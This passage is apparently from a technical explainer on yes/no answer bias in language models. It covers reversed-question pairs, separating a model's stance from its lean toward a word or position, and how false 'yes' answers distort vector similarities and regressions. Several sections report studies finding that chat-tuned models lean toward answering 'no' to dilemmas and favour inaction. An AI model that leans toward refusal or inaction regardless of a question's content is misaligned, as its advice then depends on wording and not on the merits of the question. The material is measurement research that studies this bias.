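Reading the sentence also takes more compute, since every entry in a vector needs a longer reply and usually a second model to interpret it. Huang, Lu and Cai found that a single-letter reply works if each letter stands for a complete statement, such as "I support what Elsa did" or "I oppose what Elsa did". With these letters, scores from plain and negative questions had a median correlation of 0.95.

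## Question pairs that separate judgment from answer habit

Suppose someone is on an important call when a roommate needs help. "Do you leave the meeting to help?" and "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" offer the same choice, so a consistent adviser would say "yes" to exactly one of them. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that models often say "no" to both, so their advice depends on the wording. In one of the study's dilemmas, about an endowment, the two questions differed only in that one asked whether the model approved and the other asked whether it opposed.

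The roommate example comes from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, which also reports results for everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum. On those dilemmas, people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points between the two wordings, and the four models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

A single wording could not have shown that the models lean toward "no", because they also prefer inaction to action, more strongly than people do (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). A "no" to "Do you leave?" fits both habits, but a "no" to "Do you stay?" means leaving, so it fits only the lean toward "no".

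Cheung and colleagues also compared three versions of Llama 3.1. According to Dolan, the version tuned as a chatbot leaned toward "no", while the pretrained version and one tuned on data from psychology experiments did not. Bhatt and Ivanova found the reverse for questions about properties, where instruction tuning reduced the lean. Perhaps chat tuning makes models reluctant to endorse a doubtful act, which would affect answers to dilemmas but not to questions about properties.

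### The arithmetic of a pair

Let t be the logit a model would give if it had no lean, and let b be a lean that raises the logit of "yes" whatever the question means. Reversing the question changes the sign of t but not of b:

original question: L₁ = t + b

reversed question: L₂ = −t + b

Half the difference between the two logits is the judgment, and half their sum is the lean:

(L₁ − L₂) / 2 = t

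(L₁ + L₂) / 2 = b

A model's judgment might be that a property probably doesn't apply (t = −0.4), while its bias favors "yes" (b = 1.0). Its logits are then b + t = 0.6 and b − t = 1.4, so it answers "yes" to both questions, and its judgment can't be inferred from these two answers alone. Half the difference between the logits, (0.6 − 1.4)/2 = −0.4, recovers t.

Shifting all scores by a constant requires a set of questions with a known base rate. Question pairs don't need one, because each pair contains one question whose correct answer is "yes" and one whose correct answer is "no", however rare the concept is. Pairing also estimates b separately for each question, so the bias can differ between the questions about the iguana and the trolley.

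This calculation is accurate only if both wordings have the same lean. If the leans are b₁ and b₂, half the difference between the logits is t + (b₁ − b₂)/2. Suppose the reversed wording in the example has a lean of only 0.2. Both logits are then 0.6, so half their difference is 0 and the calculation misses the model's judgment. A model with no opinion and a lean of 0.6 on both wordings would produce the same logits, so the two cases can't be told apart from these logits alone.

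Reversing a question cancels acquiescence when the two versions make opposite claims, such as "valid" and "void". It doesn't with Braun's "agree" and "disagree" wordings, because a model that simply accepts the claim gives the same answers as one that judges it true.

Without access to logits, an experimenter can sample many replies instead. In the example with b = 1.0 in both wordings, the model would say "yes" to the original question 65% of the time and to the reversed one 80% of the time. Counting each "no" to the reversed question as a "yes" to the original gives 65% and 20%, which average 42%, correctly below half. A stronger lean still cancels, but it makes the judgment harder to detect in the answers. With b = 4, the average would be 49.3%, and distinguishing that from 50% would take about 700 replies to each wording, compared with about 60 when b = 1.

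*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) applies contrast pairs to a model's internal activity. The method attaches "Yes" and "No" to each question, subtracts the average activity for each word, and searches for a direction that gives the two versions probabilities adding up to one. *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) shows that many features besides truth satisfy this condition, including the presence of irrelevant words added to the text, so consistency within pairs doesn't prove that a score measures what the model knows.

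### Splitting the lean into its parts

Half the sum of a pair measures the size of the lean but not its cause. To find the cause, Huang used 20 moral dilemmas, nearly all taken word for word from the materials of Cheung and colleagues. In each, the better overall outcome conflicts with a moral rule, in situations such as assisted suicide or paying a ransom. Ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave 1.35 million replies across 23 configurations, which differed in how much the models reasoned before answering. The main results cover 18 dilemmas because some models refused to answer the two about a vet.

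The two questions in the basic pair differ in one word, "Do you APPROVE" or "Do you OPPOSE", and both end with "Answer ONLY with yes or no." Huang also reversed the order of the options and, in other prompts, replaced the words with letters, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no. These changes were meant to separate the effect of the word "yes" from the effects of its position and its affirmative meaning.

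The letters themselves also bias answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral answers. Huang therefore swaps the meanings of the letters in half of the letter prompts.

Two verbs, two orders and two meanings of the letters make eight prompts per dilemma. Let Y be +1 if the reply means "yes" and −1 if it means "no". Let V be +1 for "approve" and −1 for "oppose", let G be +1 if "A" means "yes" and −1 if "B" does, and let O be +1 if the option meaning "yes" comes first and −1 if it comes second. Four averages over the eight prompts then separate four effects:

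stance = mean of V × Y

attachment to the affirmative verdict = mean of Y

preference for a letter = mean of G × Y

preference for a position = mean of O × Y

A model that always picks the first option scores 1 for position. It scores 0 for "yes", approval and "A" because each of these comes first in half the prompts, so the model's choices average out.

With the words "yes" and "no" there are no letters to swap, so the mean of Y combines the pull of the word with any attachment to the affirmative verdict. This mean runs from −1 (always "no") to +1 (always "yes"). For the same answers, it is twice the keying bias that Huang, Lu and Cai calculated for negative questions. The table shows results for models with reasoning off:

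| Model | Yes/no pair, "yes" first | Part from the word | Part from position | Attachment to affirmative verdict, with letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
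| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.22 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 said "no" about 95% of the time, whether the question was about approving or opposing. Most of this came from a preference for the word "no", and the rest from a preference for the second option, which here was "no". These figures are less certain than the others because Huang could not extract an answer from 19% of the replies. This left 736 complete sets of four prompts out of a planned 1,728.

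GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased when it answered with words. When it answered with letters, it chose the letter meaning "yes" about 71% of the time for both verbs. The bias was similar with numerals (+0.38) and with plus and minus signs (+0.39), so it doesn't depend on the letters themselves.

Reasoning reduced the large leans. With a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.5 went from −0.91 to −0.22 and Haiku 4.5 from −0.74 to −0.42. For Luna, the yes/no figure hardly changed as reasoning effort increased (−0.08, −0.07, −0.09), but the lean toward the affirmative verdict fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22. With the yes/no pair alone, reasoning would have seemed to have no effect on Luna.

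### What cancels and what only hides

The effects can be written out for the yes/no prompts. Let S be the stance, W the pull of the word "yes", K the attachment to the affirmative verdict and P the preference for the first option. If the effects simply add up, the four prompts give:

approve, "yes" first: S + W + K + P

oppose, "yes" first: −S + W + K + P

approve, "no" first: S + W + K − P

oppose, "no" first: −S + W + K − P

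Half the difference between "approve" and "oppose" equals S in either order, because all three habits cancel. This includes the one tied to the affirmative verdict, which yes/no prompts cannot isolate. A habit that can't be isolated doesn't distort the measure of the model's judgment if it is equally strong in both wordings.

When "yes" comes first, half the sum is W + K + P. A value near zero can mean that the model has none of these habits or that they offset each other. Reversing the order isolates P, but W and K appear together in every line, so a strong tendency to affirm could go undetected if the model had an equally strong preference for the word "no".

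Huang's study also used the Chinese words for "yes" and "no" as labels and swapped their meanings, which separates W from K. The word effect was −0.21 for GPT-5.5 and −0.28 for GPT-5.4-mini, and the verdict effect was +0.19 and +0.21, respectively. The two effects nearly cancel in both models, which fits the models' near-zero results in English.

Luna's figures don't fit this explanation. A word effect of about −0.45 would have to offset its verdict effect of +0.42 to produce the −0.03 in the table, but its word effect with the Chinese words was +0.02. English words may have a different effect. Or Luna may favour the affirmative verdict only when it has to translate its answer into an unfamiliar code, in which case ordinary yes/no questions would involve no such bias for a word effect to offset.

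The effect also depends on how the question is reversed. Huang repeated the experiment with three models, rewording the whole question in the style of Cheung and colleagues instead of swapping the verb. Luna's bias toward the affirmative verdict fell from +0.42 to +0.13, with a 95% interval that included zero. Its combined word and verdict effect in the yes/no prompts went from −0.03 to −0.29, and Haiku's overall lean went from −0.74 to −0.94. Because a lean can change considerably with the wording, it is risky to assume that a question and its reversal produce equal leans.

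Habits also fail to cancel if they change with the verb. In the prompts with numerals, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low reasoning effort had an average stance of +0.02 over both orders. The published figures imply a stance of +0.14 when the option meaning "yes" came first and −0.11 when it came second. Asking the pair in only one order would have shown a mild preference, with its direction depending on the order used.

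Time can have a similar effect. Between June and August 2026, Sonnet 4.6's preference for a position roughly halved on a matched set of prompts, from −0.18 to −0.09, although the model's identifier stayed the same. Its contrast between the two verbs stayed at −0.27. Asking both halves of a pair at about the same time is safer than comparing a new answer with an old answer to the reversed question.

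### Settled questions can hide a lean

A lean changes answers mainly when the model is close to undecided. Huang describes this with a logistic curve, in which θ is the model's stance on a dilemma, estimated from ratings, m is the size of the lean in the same units, and s sets how sharply the answers respond to the stance:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± m)/s))

Here p is the probability of favouring the better overall outcome. The sign is plus when "yes" would favour that outcome and minus when "no" would. The arithmetic is the same as for the question pair, with θ/s in place of t and m/s in place of b.

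For Claude Haiku 4.5, m/s was about −1.11 for the word. On a dilemma where the model is undecided (θ = 0), the curve gives probabilities of 25% and 75% for the two wordings, a gap of 50 points. With the same lean but θ/s at 4, the probabilities are 94.7% and 99.4%, a gap of less than 5 points.

This is why the near-zero results in Huang's study don't all mean the same thing. GPT-5.4-mini was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas, so a lean toward either word could easily have shown up, but the fitted lean was only −0.03. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on just three, and the fit suggests a sizeable lean toward "no" partly offset by a preference for the first option. Even GPT-5.4-mini was unbiased only when it answered in words; its result with letters was +0.22.

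Huang tested the formula on ten new dilemmas with Haiku, fixing the predictions before looking at the yes/no replies. For the word, the predicted average lean was −0.44 and the observed average was −0.49. For position, the predicted average was −0.37 and the observed average was −0.32; reusing the old average would have come closer. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for the word and 0.39 for position. The formula can roughly predict the average lean on a new set of questions but is not accurate enough to correct single answers.

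A strong lean toward one answer also limits how large a stance a pair of answers can show. On a scale from −1 to +1, the sizes of the stance and the lean cannot add up to more than 1. With a lean of −0.91, Sonnet 4.5's average measured stance in those prompts can be at most 0.09 in either direction, even if the model has firm views. Logits don't have this limit, which is a good reason to use them where the provider makes them available.

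### Ratings and free text

Asking for a rating also avoids a lean toward "yes" or "no". Huang had the models rate how acceptable each course of action was, using 24 versions of the question. These varied the scale (0 to 10 or 0 to 100), its direction, the wording (such as "acceptable" or "right") and the course of action being rated. The difference between the ratings of the two courses gives a stance between −1 and +1.

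Changing the version of a question typically moved a model's stance by 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale two units wide, while stances on different dilemmas spanned 1.35 to 1.98 units. Ratings were therefore fairly stable, but wording still affected them. Random sampling accounted for only about 10% of the variation between versions in the typical configuration, and 40% of repeated prompts produced identical answers. Asking a question in different words can therefore average out some of the error, but repeating the same wording would remove little of it.

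Turning a rating into a "yes" or "no" still requires a cut-off, the same difficulty as with the survey statements that Lu and colleagues used.

In the free-text version, the models described in their own words what they would do, and two other models classified each reply. Both found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 replies. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored, and in every disagreement, one found a decision and the other didn't. This method takes more compute than a one-word answer, as do the full sentences that Huang, Lu and Cai used for negative questions.

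The three methods gave similar results. The stance from free text had a median correlation of 0.87 with both the ratings and the stance from the reversed yes/no questions. This is the study's best evidence that question pairs recover a judgment, because the ratings and free text don't use "yes" or "no", so a bias toward either word couldn't have produced the agreement. The agreement doesn't show that the judgments are correct, since moral dilemmas have no answer key.

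### A high threshold or a preference for "No"

Pairs are easier to evaluate on questions that do have correct answers. Dong and colleagues wrote 1,880 questions about using a tool in a physical situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and asked whether it was a wise choice. A simple rule determines the answer. The state of the room is a whole number v, where 0 is normal, and the tool moves it by μ steps in the direction δ, which is +1 or −1. The evidence for using the tool is the number of steps by which it brings the room closer to normal:

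ΔU = |v| − |v + δμ|

A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture scores +2 in a room that is two steps too dry and −2 in a room that is already too wet. The correct answer is "yes" if the score is above zero.

For each model, Dong and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of "yes" answers at each score. The threshold τ is the score at which the curve reaches one half. A positive τ means that the model answers "yes" less often than the rule warrants. τ was positive for 18 of the 21 models that answered without reasoning and had a reliable estimate.

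These models might be cautious about using tools, or they might just favour the word "No". To find out, the researchers asked 16 models three reversed questions: whether using the tool would be unwise, whether the person should avoid it and whether it was a mistake. "No" now meant using the tool. They recoded all answers as for or against using it, and split the threshold into a part that belongs to the decision, τ_d, and a preference for "No", b:

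τ for the original wording = τ_d + b

τ for the reversed wordings = τ_d − b

Half the sum gives the threshold for the decision, and half the difference gives the preference for the word. The sum and difference had the opposite roles with logits because the reversed answers had not been recoded.

| Model | "Yes" to "wise choice" | τ, original wording | Threshold for the decision (τ_d) | Preference for "No" (b) |
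|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 15% | +3.57 | −0.42 | +3.99 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18% | +3.07 | −0.17 | +3.24 |
| GLM-4-32B | 20% | +2.56 | −0.86 | +3.42 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | +2.62 | +2.04 | +0.58 |
| gemma-2-27b | 25% | +2.50 | +2.80 | −0.30 |
| phi-4 | 36% | +1.45 | +2.19 | −0.74 |

GLM-4-32B and gemma-2-27b gave nearly the same answers to the original question but different answers to the reversed ones. GLM mostly answered "no" again, contradicting its original answers. Gemma mostly answered "yes" when asked whether using the tool was unwise or a mistake, which expresses the same cautious judgment as its original "no" answers. Shifting the scores toward "yes" would make both models answer "yes" more often to the original question, but it would make Gemma's answers to the reversed questions even more cautious.

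In four of the 16 models, the caution was almost entirely a preference for "No". Dong and colleagues conclude that it has a different cause in the other twelve. That count is somewhat high, because none of the reversed wordings gave a usable curve for two of the twelve, Qwen3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. Thresholds above 3 are extrapolations, since no question scores higher than +3, so their direction is more reliable than their size.

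As a check, the researchers applied the same method to JEV, a model that returns a probability instead of a word and so can't prefer "No". The estimated preference was −0.20, with an uncertainty of 0.24, which is consistent with zero.

The reversed wordings also changed how the results of a training experiment were interpreted. Dong and colleagues had trained four models to use tools more readily, and the training worked on the original questions. On the reversed questions, most of the change went in the opposite direction, so the training had mainly taught the models to say "Yes". It did more than that in some cases, because on two tests without yes/no answers, two of the models moved further toward acting than versions trained only to favour "Yes".

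### Pairs for concept questions

None of these experiments used questions about whether a thing has a property, so applying their results to concept questions is an inference. The tool questions are the most similar, because they have correct answers and require knowledge of what objects do. Moral dilemmas are less similar, because models are often uncertain about them, while many concept questions are easy. A bias toward yes or no would therefore probably change fewer answers to concept questions, and it would matter most for borderline properties.

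If the reversed question is "Is it false that an iguana basks in the sun?", the entry in the vector would be half the difference between the logits. If the prompt lists the options "yes" and "no", each question should appear with the options in both orders, which makes four prompts for each entry. Leaving out the list avoids order effects and halves the number of prompts.

The more serious risk is that the word "false" has no effect on the model's answer, as seems to have happened with "disagree" in some of Braun's models. Both logits are then t + b, so half their difference is zero, and the pair loses a judgment that the single question would have captured.

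Computing half the sum for a few things with known answers can reveal this mistake. Suppose t is +3 for the iguana and −3 for the trolley, with a lean of 0.5. If the model understands the reversal, half the sum is 0.5 for both. If it overlooks "false", half the sum is 3.5 for the iguana and −2.5 for the trolley. A half-sum that follows the correct answers like this suggests that the model has misread the reversed question, and the pair needs a different reversal before it can be used.

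## How false yes answers change distances between vectors

People who build vectors from yes/no answers usually compare two vectors with a single number, such as cosine similarity, rather than entry by entry, and sort or group the texts by that number. False "yes" answers make unrelated texts look more alike and texts with the same properties look less alike. Simple arithmetic can remove the false similarity, but recovering the lost similarity requires the model's saved scores.

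### Shares and correlations

For a question with base rate π, hit rate H and false-alarm rate F, the overall share of "yes" answers is:

P = πH + (1 − π)F = F + π(H − F)

If a property applies to 10% of texts, and the model says "yes" to all of these and to 30% of the others, its rate of "yes" answers, P, is 0.10 + 0.27 = 0.37. Of every 37 "yes" answers, 27 are false. The relative error is larger for rarer properties because it includes the term F/π, the false-alarm rate divided by the property's true frequency, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) points out. For a property that applies to 1% of texts, the same model would say "yes" about 31 times as often as it should.

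Statisticians call H − F Youden's J. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) shows that the measured difference between two groups is the true difference multiplied by J. If H is 1 and F is 0.3, and the property applies to 10% of one group and 30% of the other, the shares of "yes" answers are 37% and 51%, so a true difference of 20 points is measured as 14.

The covariance of two questions measures how far their answers rise and fall together across texts. Let T be the true answer (1 or 0) and A the model's answer. Given the truth, the average answer is F + (H − F)T, and the constant F has no effect on a covariance. If the model's errors on the two questions are independent, then:

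Cov(A₁, A₂) = (H₁ − F₁)(H₂ − F₂) × Cov(T₁, T₂)

For two questions like the one above, the covariance falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of its true value. The false "yes" answers also raise the variance of each question from 0.09 to 0.23. Together, these changes reduce any correlation to 0.19 of its true value, so a correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.09.

### The effect on cosine similarity

For vectors of 0s and 1s, cosine similarity is the number of questions answered "yes" for both texts, divided by the square root of the product of their "yes" counts. If there are 1,000 questions, each true of 10% of texts, and all are answered correctly, every text has about 100 "yes" answers. Two unrelated texts share about 10 of them, so their similarity is about 0.10. Two texts with the same true answers have a similarity of 1.

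If F is 0.3 for every question and H is still 1, every text has about 370 "yes" answers. Two unrelated texts share about 137 of them by chance (0.37 × 370), so their similarity is 0.37. Two texts with the same true answers share the 100 true ones and about 81 false ones (0.3 × 0.3 × 900), so their similarity is 181/370, or about 0.49.

A common repair is centring, which subtracts each question's average answer (here 0.37) from every entry in its column:

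| | Unrelated texts | Texts with the same true answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| False-alarm rate of 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| False-alarm rate of 0.3, centred | 0.00 | 0.19 |

Centring returns the similarity between unrelated texts to zero, but texts that should be identical have a similarity of only 0.19. In this example, centring doesn't change the ranking of pairs, because it subtracts 0.37 from every similarity and divides the result by 0.63. It does change the ranking when some questions draw many more "yes" answers than others, because those questions dominate the uncentred similarity.

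Asking more questions can make up for the loss. With m questions, the centred similarities of unrelated texts scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√m, which is 0.03 for 1,000 questions and 0.10 for 100. A similarity of 0.19 therefore stands out clearly with 1,000 questions but barely with 100. Detecting a weak relation between two texts takes about 28 times as many questions as it would with correct answers (1/0.19²). These estimates assume that errors are independent, but a model that wrongly answers yes when asked whether a text is about health will probably also answer yes when asked whether it is about medicine.

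### Moving the cut-off before the answers become 0 and 1

A model with H = 1 and F = 0.3 may score every true case above every false one but use a cut-off that is too low. Raising the cut-off would then reduce F to 0 and restore the similarity of matching texts to 1. Once the scores have been converted to 0s and 1s, nobody can tell which 27 of the 37 "yes" answers are false.

Real scores overlap, so some loss is unavoidable. The table below uses the bell-curve model from the background section, with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and a base rate of 10%. All vectors are centred, so unrelated texts have a similarity of 0 in every row.

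| Entries in the vector | Share of "yes" | Similarity of texts with the same true answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0/1 answers, lenient cut-off (c = −0.5) | 37% | 0.15 |
| 0/1 answers, neutral cut-off (c = 0) | 23% | 0.24 |
| 0/1 answers, strict cut-off (c = +0.75) | 10% | 0.32 |
| Logits | – | 0.26 |
| Probabilities that the property applies | – | 0.41 |

A better cut-off more than doubles the similarity without changing the model. Logits don't need a cut-off, and centring them removes any constant lean. Centred logits still do worse than the strict cut-off, because most texts lack the property and the differences between their logits are noise. Converting each logit into the probability that the property applies, given the 10% base rate, gives most of these texts values close to zero and keeps the most information. But it requires estimates of both the lean and the base rate.

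The best cut-off in this example corresponds to a probability of about 0.33. In *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) got their best results on three text tasks with a cut-off of about 0.3. The match is partly luck, because half of the training texts for each question came from the group of texts the question was written to pick out. This probably makes their models' probabilities too high for ordinary texts.

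Reducing a property to yes or no does more harm when the property is a matter of degree, such as a text's formality. In the *smartcor* (2026) simulations, splitting each of two continuous variables into equal halves lowered their correlation from 0.8 to about 0.59.

### Why half "yes" is the wrong target for rare concepts

Calibration methods that subtract the average score push the answers to each question toward an even split between "yes" and "no". Suppose a model has perfect scores for a property that applies to 10% of texts. A cut-off that produces 50% "yes" answers accepts all the true cases and 44% of the false ones, so four out of five "yes" answers are wrong. The centred similarity of texts with the same true answers falls from 1 to 0.11. That is lower than the biased model's 0.19 above, even though this model had no bias before calibration.

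Subtracting the mean logit has nearly the same effect, because the mean lies close to the centre of the false cases. With a sensitivity of 2, about 48% of texts would score above it. The subtraction is harmful only if zero is then used as the cut-off, since otherwise it just centres the logits. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) gives the assumption that answers are equally frequent as the main limitation of its own method.

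A share of "yes" close to the base rate is a better target, as the strict cut-off in the table suggests, but the base rate is usually unknown. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines for models that grade other models' answers, recovers it by solving the formula for P:

π = (P − F) / (H − F)

The values of H and F come from a sample with known answers. In the example, (0.37 − 0.30)/0.70 gives the correct 0.10. But the estimate is unstable when H − F is small. The smallest model in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) accepted 78.6% of wrong answers on one benchmark, and its two error rates summed to 0.908, so H − F was 0.092. With that model, an error of one percentage point in the measured share of "yes" answers moves the estimated base rate by 11 points, which is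 more than the base rate of many concepts. Even a good estimate corrects only the share of "yes" answers, not the individual answers.

### Questions that always get a "yes"

A question that gets a "yes" for every text carries no information but still raises cosine similarity. If two unrelated texts each have about 10 correct "yes" answers to 100 questions and share one of them, their similarity is about 0.10. Adding ten questions that always get a "yes" raises it to about 11/20 = 0.55. *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* criticises an earlier method because many of its questions consistently get a "yes".

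Questions that always get a "yes" don't change Euclidean distance, because two texts never differ on them. For vectors of 0s and 1s, this distance is the square root of the number of questions on which two texts differ, here √18 or about 4.2. Scattered false "yes" answers do change it. With a false-alarm rate of 0.3 on the original 100 questions, unrelated texts differ on 47 questions instead of 18, and texts with the same true answers differ on 38 instead of none.

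Centring turns a column of 1s into a column of 0s, which solves the problem for cosine similarity too. Dividing each column by its standard deviation as well is risky. If 99% of texts get a "yes" to a question, the few that get a "no" receive a value of about −10, and two texts that share this "no" will look closely related because of that one question. Dropping such questions is safer.

### What a regression absorbs

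Researchers also use the answers to predict outcomes such as how many people read an article. A regression normally includes an intercept, a constant that absorbs whatever is the same for every text. A question that always gets a "yes" therefore adds no information beyond the intercept. A constant lean in the logits changes the intercept but not the estimated effect of the property.

The intercept can't absorb scattered false "yes" answers. Suppose articles about health get 100 more readers than others, and the model answers "Is it about health?" with the error rates from the first example. Only 27% of the articles with a "yes" are about health (10 out of 37), and none of those with a "no" are. The estimated effect is therefore 27 readers instead of 100. In general, the regression multiplies the true effect by:

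(H − F) × π(1 − π) / (P(1 − P))

*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) credits this kind of result to Aigner (1973), and adds that a language model's errors can depend on the outcome. In its LinkedIn data, the model missed mainly the better-paid members of the group it was meant to identify, and these misses accounted for the whole bias. A larger sample makes such an estimate look more precise without reducing its bias. Correlated questions can add to the bias. In simulations in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), the bias from a misclassified predictor grew as its correlation with another predictor increased.

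An intercept also doesn't correct a bias that differs between groups. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives an example in which a model's scores are too high by δ/2 for one group and too low by δ/2 for another group of the same size. The average error is zero, but the estimated difference between the groups is wrong by δ.

### A lean that varies from text to text

So far we have assumed that each question has the same error rates for every text. A real model's error rates can vary widely between texts. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, leaned toward yes on log excerpts from one source and toward no on excerpts from another. In a similar example from Fiedler, Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, and its H − F was 0.38 for answers written by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers written by Gemma 3.

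Suppose H is 1 for all texts, but F is 0.5 for chatty texts and 0.1 for terse ones. Two unrelated chatty texts then have a cosine similarity of 0.55, almost the same as two terse texts with identical true answers (0.57). Centring, which subtracts each question's average across texts, doesn't solve this. If half the texts are chatty, each average is 0.37. After subtracting it, the similarity is +0.12 between two unrelated chatty texts and −0.14 between a chatty text and a terse one. An algorithm that groups texts by similarity might therefore separate chatty texts from terse ones, and a reader could mistake the groups for different topics.

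For logits, the situation can be written as:

logit for text i and question j = tᵢⱼ + aⱼ + bᵢ

Here t is the content, a is the question's lean and b is the text's lean. Centring each question removes a but not b. Because b is added to every entry of a text's vector, it raises the covariance of every pair of questions by the variance of b. If the content has a variance of 4 and the text's lean has a variance of 1, two unrelated questions will correlate at 0.2, and a true correlation of −0.5 will shrink to −0.2.

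Psychologists know this pattern from questionnaires, where people differ in how readily they agree (their acquiescence). *The Developmental Psychometrics of Big Five Self-Reports* (Soto, John and colleagues, 2008) analysed the answers of 230,047 people aged 10 to 20 to a personality test with 44 statements. The test measures five traits, but the 20-year-olds' answers had a sixth component, on which 38 of the 44 statements had positive weights, whatever their content. It disappeared when the researchers subtracted each person's average answer and divided by the spread of that person's answers. The variance in acquiescence was twice as large at age 10 as at age 20 (0.14 against 0.07), and at age 10 the fifth trait hardly stood out from the extra component.

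The equivalent for texts would be to subtract each text's average answer. But a long news article has more properties than a one-line message, and subtracting the average would remove that real difference along with the lean toward yes. Soto and colleagues had the same problem because their test had more statements worded toward a trait than against it. They therefore calculated each person's average from 16 pairs of opposites, such as "Is talkative" and "Tends to be quiet", whose content roughly cancels. Questions about texts could include some opposites for the same purpose.

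Anyone looking for the main dimensions in a table of answers may mistake a shared tendency to say yes for a real dimension. In the simulations in *Awareness Is Bliss* (D'Urso, Tijmstra and colleagues, 2022), strong acquiescence often appeared as an extra factor in balanced questionnaires, where half the items are reversed. Leaving this factor out distorted the estimates for the others, and so did including it and then applying a standard procedure designed to link each item to a single factor.

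Without reversed items, the lean toward yes is harder to notice because it looks like agreement between the questions. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models 29 personality and risk measures in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. On measures with few or no reversed items, the models' answers looked highly consistent, with reliability scores (Cronbach's α) of 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced measures, consistency fell to nearly zero. Most sets of concept questions have no reversed items, so high correlations between their answers are weak evidence that the questions measure something in common.

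### What paired answers change

*Random intercept EFA of personality scales* describes balanced questionnaires as the standard remedy. Balancing corrects total scores, but a vector keeps each answer as a separate entry. In *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2*, modeling the individual items required an acquiescence factor even though the test was balanced, while the total scores did not require one.

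Reversing half the questions in a vector leaves the false similarity between texts unchanged. After recoding, a text's lean toward yes adds b to its entries for the original questions and −b to its entries for the reversed ones. When we multiply the entries of two texts, the leans contribute b₁b₂ for each original question and (−b₁)(−b₂), which is also b₁b₂, for each reversed one.

Asking every question in both wordings and taking half the difference between the two logits removes the yes-bias, because a and b both cancel if the two wordings have the same lean toward "yes". This also removes the false difference δ between groups in a regression. A question that gets a "yes" in both wordings has an entry close to zero if the two logits are similar.

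With 0/1 answers, half the difference between the answers to the two wordings is +½ for "yes" then "no", −½ for "no" then "yes", and 0 when both answers are the same. Suppose the model has H = 1 and F = 0.3 in both wordings because it favours the word "yes". A mistake then produces a 0 instead of the wrong sign. If the errors in the two wordings are independent, the centred similarity of texts with the same true answers rises from 0.19 to 0.46. Asking the original question twice would raise it only to 0.32, even if the errors in the two attempts were independent, which is unlikely with identical wording.

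Paired answers still need centring, because most properties are absent from most texts, so unrelated texts share many entries of −½. Keeping the graded half-differences is also better than counting every positive one as a "yes", because that neutral cut-off is too lenient for rare properties.

The cancellation is rarely perfect. According to *Measuring single constructs by single items*, cancellation requires acquiescence to be equally strong on both kinds of item and to have the same effect whether or not an item contains a negation, which is improbable. *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests* adds that acquiescence can't be expected to affect all items equally. A lean towards yes also affects a model's 0/1 answers unequally, since it changes only answers close to the cut-off.

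Researchers can also use pairs to measure how much the lean varies between respondents. Meyer and colleagues correlated respondents' average answers to the original items with their averages on the reversed ones. Content moves this correlation (ρ) toward −1 and the lean moves it toward +1, so the lean's share of the variance between respondents is (1 + ρ)/2. For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the models, so the lean accounted for 9% of the variance among people and 84% among models.

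These figures describe differences between models, and one model's lean may vary much less between texts. The same calculation would work for texts if a question's original and reversed logits replaced the averages. Random noise moves ρ toward zero and the estimated share toward 50%, so a share near 50% could come from noisy answers or from a varying lean.

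## Concept vectors built by checking every feature

Psychologists have described concepts with vectors of properties since the 1970s. They ask people to list what they know about concepts such as giraffes and hammers. They collect the answers in a table called a set of feature norms, with a row for each concept and a column for each property. In the simplest kind, a 1 means somebody listed the property for that concept.

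A 0 then means only that nobody mentioned the feature. Most people list "has a long neck" for giraffes and swans but for little else. Yet when asked, most agree that a duck, a beer bottle and a cello have long necks too, according to Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Enhanced Semantic Feature Norms for 786 Concepts*. *COMPS* (2022), the source of the iguana and trolley sentences, reports that people had listed "can breathe" for only 6 of 152 animals in one popular set of norms. Researchers who treated the other 146 zeros as "false" would have marked a model wrong for saying that those animals breathe, and the model would have seemed to have a yes-bias.

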